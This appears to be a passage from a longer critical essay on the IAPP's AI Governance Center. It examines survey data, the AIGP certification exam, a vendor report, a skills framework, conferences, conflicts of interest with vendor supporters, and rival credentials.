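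These are companies' accounts of their own programs, and none describes a serious failure. Most of the companies are also large. A firm with 60 employees can't copy Mastercard's program, and the IAPP expects smaller organizations to start with a senior generalist.

### How much the survey figures can bear

77% of respondents said their organization was working on AI governance, rising to nearly 90% among those already using AI. Among organizations not yet using it, the figure was 30%, which Sentinella and colleagues suggest may reveal a "governance first" approach. But a yes might mean only that someone had drafted a policy. About a year before the survey, Casovan told the MIT Sloan panel that most organizations lacked strong programs for any type of AI.

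The answers about resources support her. About 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient, and 18% called it sufficient. Only 10 of 671 expected to need no additional staff in the next year, yet just 8% of organizations were recruiting AI governance professionals. Nearly half cited a poor understanding of AI as an obstacle, while only 10% cited a lack of board support. So most boards apparently supported AI governance but funded little of it.

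AdExchanger introduced its interview with two other figures that it attributed to recent IAPP research. It reported that 67% say primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function, and that 48% of companies lack the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals. Both look like misreadings. The 67% appears in an IAPP infographic for the 2025 report beside the words "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function", but it is the share of respondents at such organizations who were confident of complying with the AI Act. The privacy function led AI governance at 22% of organizations.

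The 48% matches a figure in IAPP's *Navigate* (2025), a ranking of digital risks in which 48% of more than 600 respondents selected a lack of budget and resources for governance as a top risk. This doesn't measure the share of companies that are short of money, because people can worry about underfunding without working somewhere underfunded. The ranking probably draws on a 74-question survey of IAPP members, conducted between April and June 2025 and described in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025).

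In IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), only 20% chose the same risk, but the lower share doesn't show that budgets improved, because respondents in 2026 could pick only three risks. In 2025 they must have picked more than four each on average, since the top ten add up to 445%. LaLonde and Jones (2026) still say in *Digital Risk Report 2026* that inadequate budgets prevent organizations from modernizing their data mapping, vendor management and hiring. The internet provider needed data mapping and vendor management to find its agent.

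Casovan told AdExchanger that the IAPP surveys privacy professionals, "which introduces a little bias", but that AI governance is still clearly drawing in privacy teams. The bias may be larger than she suggests, because people who join a governance association are more likely than most to work somewhere that takes governance seriously. So 77% is probably too high for organizations in general, and even 22% may overstate how often privacy teams lead AI governance. Her claim about privacy teams' involvement is safer, since 57% of respondents expected it to increase.

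### Buyers, frontier labs and catastrophic risk

In her column of 2 December 2026, Casovan applied the same thinking to the future of AI as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic had just published new letters on the need for guardrails and regulation to slow AI development. Casovan wrote that the important decisions aren't only for developers in frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. People who buy, use and govern AI also have "a crucial role to play". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already written that the risks depend on the societies that govern AI as well as on its builders. Casovan mainly added the role of customers and workplaces.

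She also said that people in the United States, especially on the coasts, talk mostly about catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Elsewhere she finds more emphasis on near-term risks from systems already in use, which the EU AI Act addresses. Speakers on her Brussels panel on AI assurance worried that fear of catastrophe could overshadow current problems, but they recognized that both kinds of risk need research and mitigation.

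Casovan sees common ground between the two camps because both want people at the center. She wrote that people should direct how AI grows and stay involved throughout a system's life. She found the same emphasis in Canada's AI for All strategy and in a remark by the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that "People will define the impact of AI." These are slogans more than policies, and she hoped the idea would move "beyond rhetoric" in 2027.

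Keeping people involved means different things at the two organizations, though. At the internet provider, it could mean that an employee approves every account suspension, which the company can arrange by itself. At a frontier lab, it means that people decide whether to build a more capable system and how fast, and the internet provider has no say in that decision.

Two days later, Casovan's IAPP colleague Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that the first laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, treat a model as a finished object to be reviewed at certain points. The newest proposals would instead regulate the speed of development. The column's title names the concern behind them, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. That could happen inside a lab before any customer has access. Casovan's steps all start with a system that an organization has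 or is about to get. The provider can switch off its agent, but it can't inspect a model that the lab hasn't released, and canceling its subscription would do little to slow the lab.

Deployers can reduce some of the risks of advanced AI. An agent that can't suspend accounts will do less damage whether the vendor made a mistake or the model behaves in ways nobody intended, and large customers can demand evidence of safety before they buy. But these measures work only on models that labs offer for sale. Casovan's case for shared responsibility is therefore strong for the harms of everyday use and much weaker for dangers that arise during development, which the labs or their regulators would have to address. She accepts that the two kinds of risk may need different approaches, but she doesn't explain what a buyer could do about dangers during development.

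## What has the AI Governance Center produced, and how far did Casovan shape it?

The Center's output includes an exam, research reports, conferences, a textbook and a framework of jobs and skills. Casovan is the only person named on the framework and on a 2026 report about vendors. She is one of 45 people who wrote chapters for the textbook, and other people write the exam.

When the IAPP hired Casovan, it announced that she would be its "primary thought leader and public voice" on AI governance. It said she would also give strategic direction to the Center's publications, contribute to them, and lead its dealings with companies, senior policymakers, regulators and international organizations. The announcement did not mention running a certification program.

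The Center also existed before Casovan joined it. In May 2023, Tech Brew (2023) reported that privacy executives from Google, Microsoft and IBM were advising the newly formed Center, which aimed to turn privacy professionals into AI governance leaders. The IAPP had therefore chosen the Center's main audience before it hired her.

### The AIGP exam

The IAPP released the first body of knowledge, the list of what the AIGP exam tests, in June 2023. eDiscovery Today's *AI Governance Professional Body of Knowledge Released by IAPP* credits the IAPP's certification team, which had consulted specialists in privacy, law, ethics and computer science. The IAPP's training team built an accompanying course the same year.

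Casovan arrived that October. The IAPP (2024) announced the exam on 5 March 2024, and about 200 people sat it in Washington on 4 April, according to Swift (2024), in *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance*. The exam now has 85 scored questions and 15 unscored ones, and candidates get two and three quarter hours, according to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. The IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) divides the material into four domains:

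| Domain | Questions | Example of what a candidate should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | Define who is responsible for what |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Explain which systems fall into each risk category of the EU AI Act |
| III. Governing AI development | 21–25 | Document where training data came from |
| IV. Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Set up controls for switching a model off |

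These ranges come from version 2.0.1, which took effect on 3 February 2025. Version 2.1 replaced it on 2 February 2026. The IAPP mentions no new domains or ranges in its summary of the changes, so the table probably still applies.

The bigger revision came in 2025. According to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, the IAPP reduced seven domains to four and dropped the history of AI, laws not yet adopted, a domain on "ongoing issues and concerns", and material it considered too technical. It added the differences between developers, deployers and users, and the impact assessment that a deployer should perform or review on the model it selects. The IAPP wanted the exam to cover practical duties rather than theoretical questions. But it still promises "knowledge of debated issues surrounding AI governance" on its credential page, a claim that is harder to justify without the domain on ongoing issues.

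Version 2.1 made smaller changes. It widened the part on the EU AI Act to include other AI laws that have passed, and it added the word "system" in many places where the text had referred only to models. The second change has some practical value because a system like the internet provider's agent combines a model with permissions to read records and suspend accounts, and much of the possible harm comes from the permissions.

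An exam development board approves the body of knowledge. According to the IAPP's *AIGP Exam Development Board*, such boards also write and review exam questions, and the IAPP recruits members through an annual call for volunteers. The IAPP reviews the body of knowledge every year, although in 2023 its certification director, Doug Forman, expected a review every six months. Even reviews every six months can be too slow to keep up with changes in the law. The EU moved the start dates of its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026, after version 2.1 of the body of knowledge had taken effect.

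Casovan's documented part in this work is modest. In *What makes an AI governance professional*, an interview for the IAPP's own podcast, Bracy says the Center's work under her includes "helping to inform" training and certification, which leaves the extent of her involvement unclear. In public she has mostly promoted the exam. She said in the launch announcement that certifications establish a "common level of competencies", and she spoke about the AIGP at an online meeting of the IAPP's Halifax chapter in May 2025, according to the IAPP's list of her contributions.

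It is also unclear how many people hold the certificate, because the IAPP does not appear to publish a current number. More than 4,000 people had signed up for the training by March 2024, and the IAPP later sold its 10,000th training. Casovan, Brown and Ibeji, in *AI governance professionals*, marked that milestone with an online discussion of the job. These figures mainly show demand for the training. Some buyers will never have taken the exam or will have failed it, and some people may have passed after studying on their own.

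### The ecosystem map and the vendor report

Casovan's own work is easier to identify in the Center's research. *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem* (Casovan and Sentinella, 2025) sorts the participants in AI governance into 15 types. They include legislators, regulators, standard setters, investors, developers and deployers. They also include professional associations, such as the IAPP, which supply "knowledge, education and community".

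The map helps newcomers see who does what, but it leaves out some people affected by AI systems they don't use. A job applicant rejected by a résumé-ranking tool, for example, is not an end user, so the map includes them only through civil society groups that might take up their case. The map also lists accreditation as a service of legal and advisory vendors, although certifiers normally get accreditation from a national body.

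The map had two groups of vendors: one for assurance and tools, the other for services, compliance and advice. The IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), published on 28 January, turned them into four. The internet provider with the unexpected AI agent might use any of them:

| Category | What vendors offer | What the internet provider might buy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and compliance | Help with internal rules, risk records and legal duties | Software that records each use of AI and who is responsible for it |
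| Technical assessments and evaluations | Tests of data, performance, safety and fairness | A test of how often the agent misstates a bill |
| Assurance and auditing | Independent checks against policies, standards or laws | An outside audit of whether the agent stays within its limits |
| Consulting and advisory | Help with strategy, readiness and staff skills | Advice on who should approve new AI features |

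The new categories improve the map, which had grouped external auditors with companies that sell governance software. Separating them makes it easier to notice when one firm offers to advise a client and then audit it. The IAPP acknowledges that many vendors work across several categories and that the boundaries may change.

The report relies mainly on public information, which is often the vendors' own marketing. It covers only "comprehensive" providers, so it leaves out companies that sell a single testing tool, even if that tool is all the internet provider needs. The IAPP calls the list a starting point and invites missing vendors to submit their details. A buyer can use the list to find candidates but would still have to check whether their products work.

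Casovan is the report's only named contributor, so she probably had more influence on the four categories than anyone else. Other reports, including the 2025 one on the profession, were more clearly joint efforts. *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* (Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry, 2024), produced with FTI Consulting, covers the main difficulties of building an AI governance program.

### The skills framework and the textbook

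In September 2025, The Privacy Advisor Podcast's *What makes an AI governance professional* (2025) called the textbook "forthcoming" and said Casovan was still drafting the framework. The IAPP has since published both.

Casovan's most substantial individual product at the Center is the *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published on 30 September 2026. She set out to define who does AI governance work, what their tasks are and what they need to know. She drew on the IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026 and on British and American research into AI assurance. She and her colleagues also collected public job advertisements from January to July 2026 that explicitly asked for AI governance work, covering several regions and industries.

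They sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. They then described each job using a template from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had already done something similar for cybersecurity. The Center's advisory board commented on drafts, as did outside specialists, including some from the World Anti-Doping Agency, which has its own professional standards. One part of the framework covers the executives who oversee AI governance, and the other covers the professionals who carry it out.

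The main finding is that AI governance is spread across many jobs. That fits Casovan's view that responsibility should be shared, and it could help a company notice that two teams are doing the same review. The method probably misses some people who govern AI, such as a customer service manager who decides what a chatbot may do, because the advertisement for that job may never have used the phrase "AI governance". The surveys should include some of these people, although they mostly reach those already connected to the IAPP.

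In its candidate handbook, the IAPP (2024) recommends the AIGP to lawyers, data scientists, project managers and social scientists. If their work differs as much as the framework suggests, one exam can test only what they have in common. Casovan hopes that later versions of the framework will link the job profiles to a European competence standard or to education, but says the market has to mature first.

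Casovan had a much smaller part in the textbook. IAPP's *AI Governance*, published in 2026, has 388 pages and is the official text for the AIGP. Kevin Fumai, a lawyer at Oracle, was lead author and edited it with Colin Caleb. Both sit on the Center's advisory board, so the book is closely tied to the Center. However, Bracy's account of the Center's work under Casovan does not establish that the book was her work.

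### The conferences

The IAPP held its AI Governance Global conference in Boston in early November 2023, about three weeks after announcing Casovan's appointment, so other people must have planned most of it. She spoke there about AI accountability, and at the 2024 conference she gave an introductory session and moderated one on auditing. In 2025, the IAPP held separate European and North American editions. She spoke on liability at the European one and moderated a session on company boards at the North American one. Bracy includes the conferences in the work Casovan has led, but it is unclear how much of the program she chooses.

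In 2026 the IAPP also combined AI governance with its older subjects. It held Privacy. Security. Risk. + AI Governance in Seattle in October. Its Europe Congress in Brussels in November ran alongside the Global Privacy Assembly, which brought in regulators from around the world. This fits Casovan's view that privacy and AI governance are converging. The IAPP may also find one large conference easier to sell than two smaller ones.

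In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan wrote that the Seattle discussions had moved from principles to implementation. They focused particularly on AI that arrives through software a company already uses, the problem in Casovan's chatbot example. Casovan reported a similar change in Brussels. Neither is neutral, since Casovan works for the organizer and Houlihan works for IDA Ireland, which encourages American companies to expand in Ireland. But a focus on vendor updates and audit evidence is more useful to someone running a program than another introduction to the AI Act.

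### Selling training and measuring the need for it

The IAPP sells AI governance training, certifies people who pass its exam, and publishes research that finds a shortage of qualified people. When it began selling the course, its chief executive, Trevor Hughes, said the world needed "tens of thousands of professionals" to do this work. In March 2024 he cited the 4,000 training sign-ups as a sign of a "societal push", which comes close to using the IAPP's own sales as evidence of need.

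At the store's listed prices, a nonmember pays $2,089 for the printed textbook, online training and exam. The IAPP is a not-for-profit organization, so that money doesn't go to shareholders, but it still has a reason to want the profession to grow. The connection is explicit in Casovan's skills framework, which describes the classification as a baseline for the IAPP's research, training and engagement.

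The shortage may still be real. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that 32% of the more than 3,000 people polled in 2025 by ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security specialists, worked in organizations that gave no employees any AI training. But ISACA also sells AI training. Better evidence would come from a source that doesn't, or from records of what went wrong in organizations without trained staff.

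The IAPP bars members of its training advisory board from serving on an exam development board and requires them to sign a conflict-of-interest form. These rules reduce the risk that people who know the exam questions will shape the course, but they don't address the IAPP's interest in finding that employers need more certified staff.

### What "policy neutral" covers

The IAPP describes itself as policy neutral, which seems to mean that it takes no side on what AI laws should say. It prints a note to that effect above opinion articles, including Casovan's December column. This is slightly awkward in her case because her job is to speak for the organization, so when she calls for independent audits, readers can't tell whether the IAPP agrees.

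Being neutral on laws is also different from being independent of companies. The Vendor Report says that the IAPP wants to advance the AI governance community, "including vendors", while giving buyers an objective view of the market. Those aims can conflict. Credo AI, a software vendor, published the 2025 report on the profession with the IAPP, and its chief executive, Navrina Singh, sits on the Center's advisory board, according to the IAPP's *AI governance*. Evi Fuelle of Credo AI also wrote for the textbook. Another vendor, OneTrust (2023), announced at the 2023 conference that it had become a "foundational supporter" of the Center. The IAPP has said that it could not do its work to advance AI governance as a profession without such supporters.

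The advisory board's 18 members include a lawyer from OpenAI, executives from Adobe and Intuit, professors from Oxford and Brown, and a Singaporean regulator, but nobody from a consumer group or a labor union. The IAPP's *AI Governance Center Advisory Board* presents this mix as a source of "sectoral and regional perspectives". People who do AI governance work are clearly useful for explaining what it involves, but less useful for judging whether it protects anyone outside the company.

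There is no sign that a supporter changed the Vendor Report's content. Including only comprehensive providers favors companies with broad products over specialists, but the need to limit the list could also explain that choice. I think the IAPP should state next to each vendor's entry whether that company funds, advises or publishes with the Center. This would be easy to do and would let buyers judge for themselves.

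### Rival credentials and the missing evidence

The IAPP calls the AIGP and its privacy certifications "the only globally trusted credentials in our fields". That claim is doubtful given the competition. ISACA offers credentials in AI auditing, AI security management and AI risk, and plans to add one in AI governance in early 2027. Leland's *AI Governance Certification*, a commercial career guide, lists others, including an EXIN credential focused on AI compliance and the EU AI Act. The guide still rates the AIGP the strongest broad option for people in privacy, policy, legal, risk and compliance jobs.

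The AIGP also seems to lack the outside accreditation that four of the IAPP's privacy credentials have. The IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* says that the American accreditation body ANAB recognizes those four under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The IAPP was still listing the same four in September 2026. A rival, TRECCERT, says that ANAB has accredited its certifications for individuals who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001. The AIGP's absence from the list does not show that the exam is poor, and the IAPP may not have applied yet. But employers apparently lack the outside check on the AIGP's process that they have on TRECCERT's.

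Even accreditation would not show that certified people do the job better. The IAPP says the credential demonstrates that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in AI, which is a strong claim to base on a 100-question exam. The IAPP also says the questions mostly test whether candidates can remember, understand, apply and analyze. They focus less on the two highest levels of the scale it uses, judging between options and producing something new. An AI governance lead has to do both when the customer service manager wants to keep a vendor's update.

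There appears to be no published study of whether AIGP holders govern AI better than other people with similar experience. AlgeriaTech repeats an estimate that holders in legal and compliance jobs at large companies earn about $200,000 on average, but salaries can't settle the question, since many of these holders were presumably well-paid lawyers before they took the exam. There is also little outside criticism of the AIGP specifically. Leland's warning that no certification proves practical ability on its own applies equally to rival certifications.

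The IAPP could find out more at fairly low cost by giving holders and equally experienced nonholders the same case, such as the internet provider's new agent. Assessors could then grade the safeguards each person proposed without knowing who held the certification. If holders did no better, the exam might still be a reasonable way to learn the vocabulary and the law, but employers would have less reason to require it.
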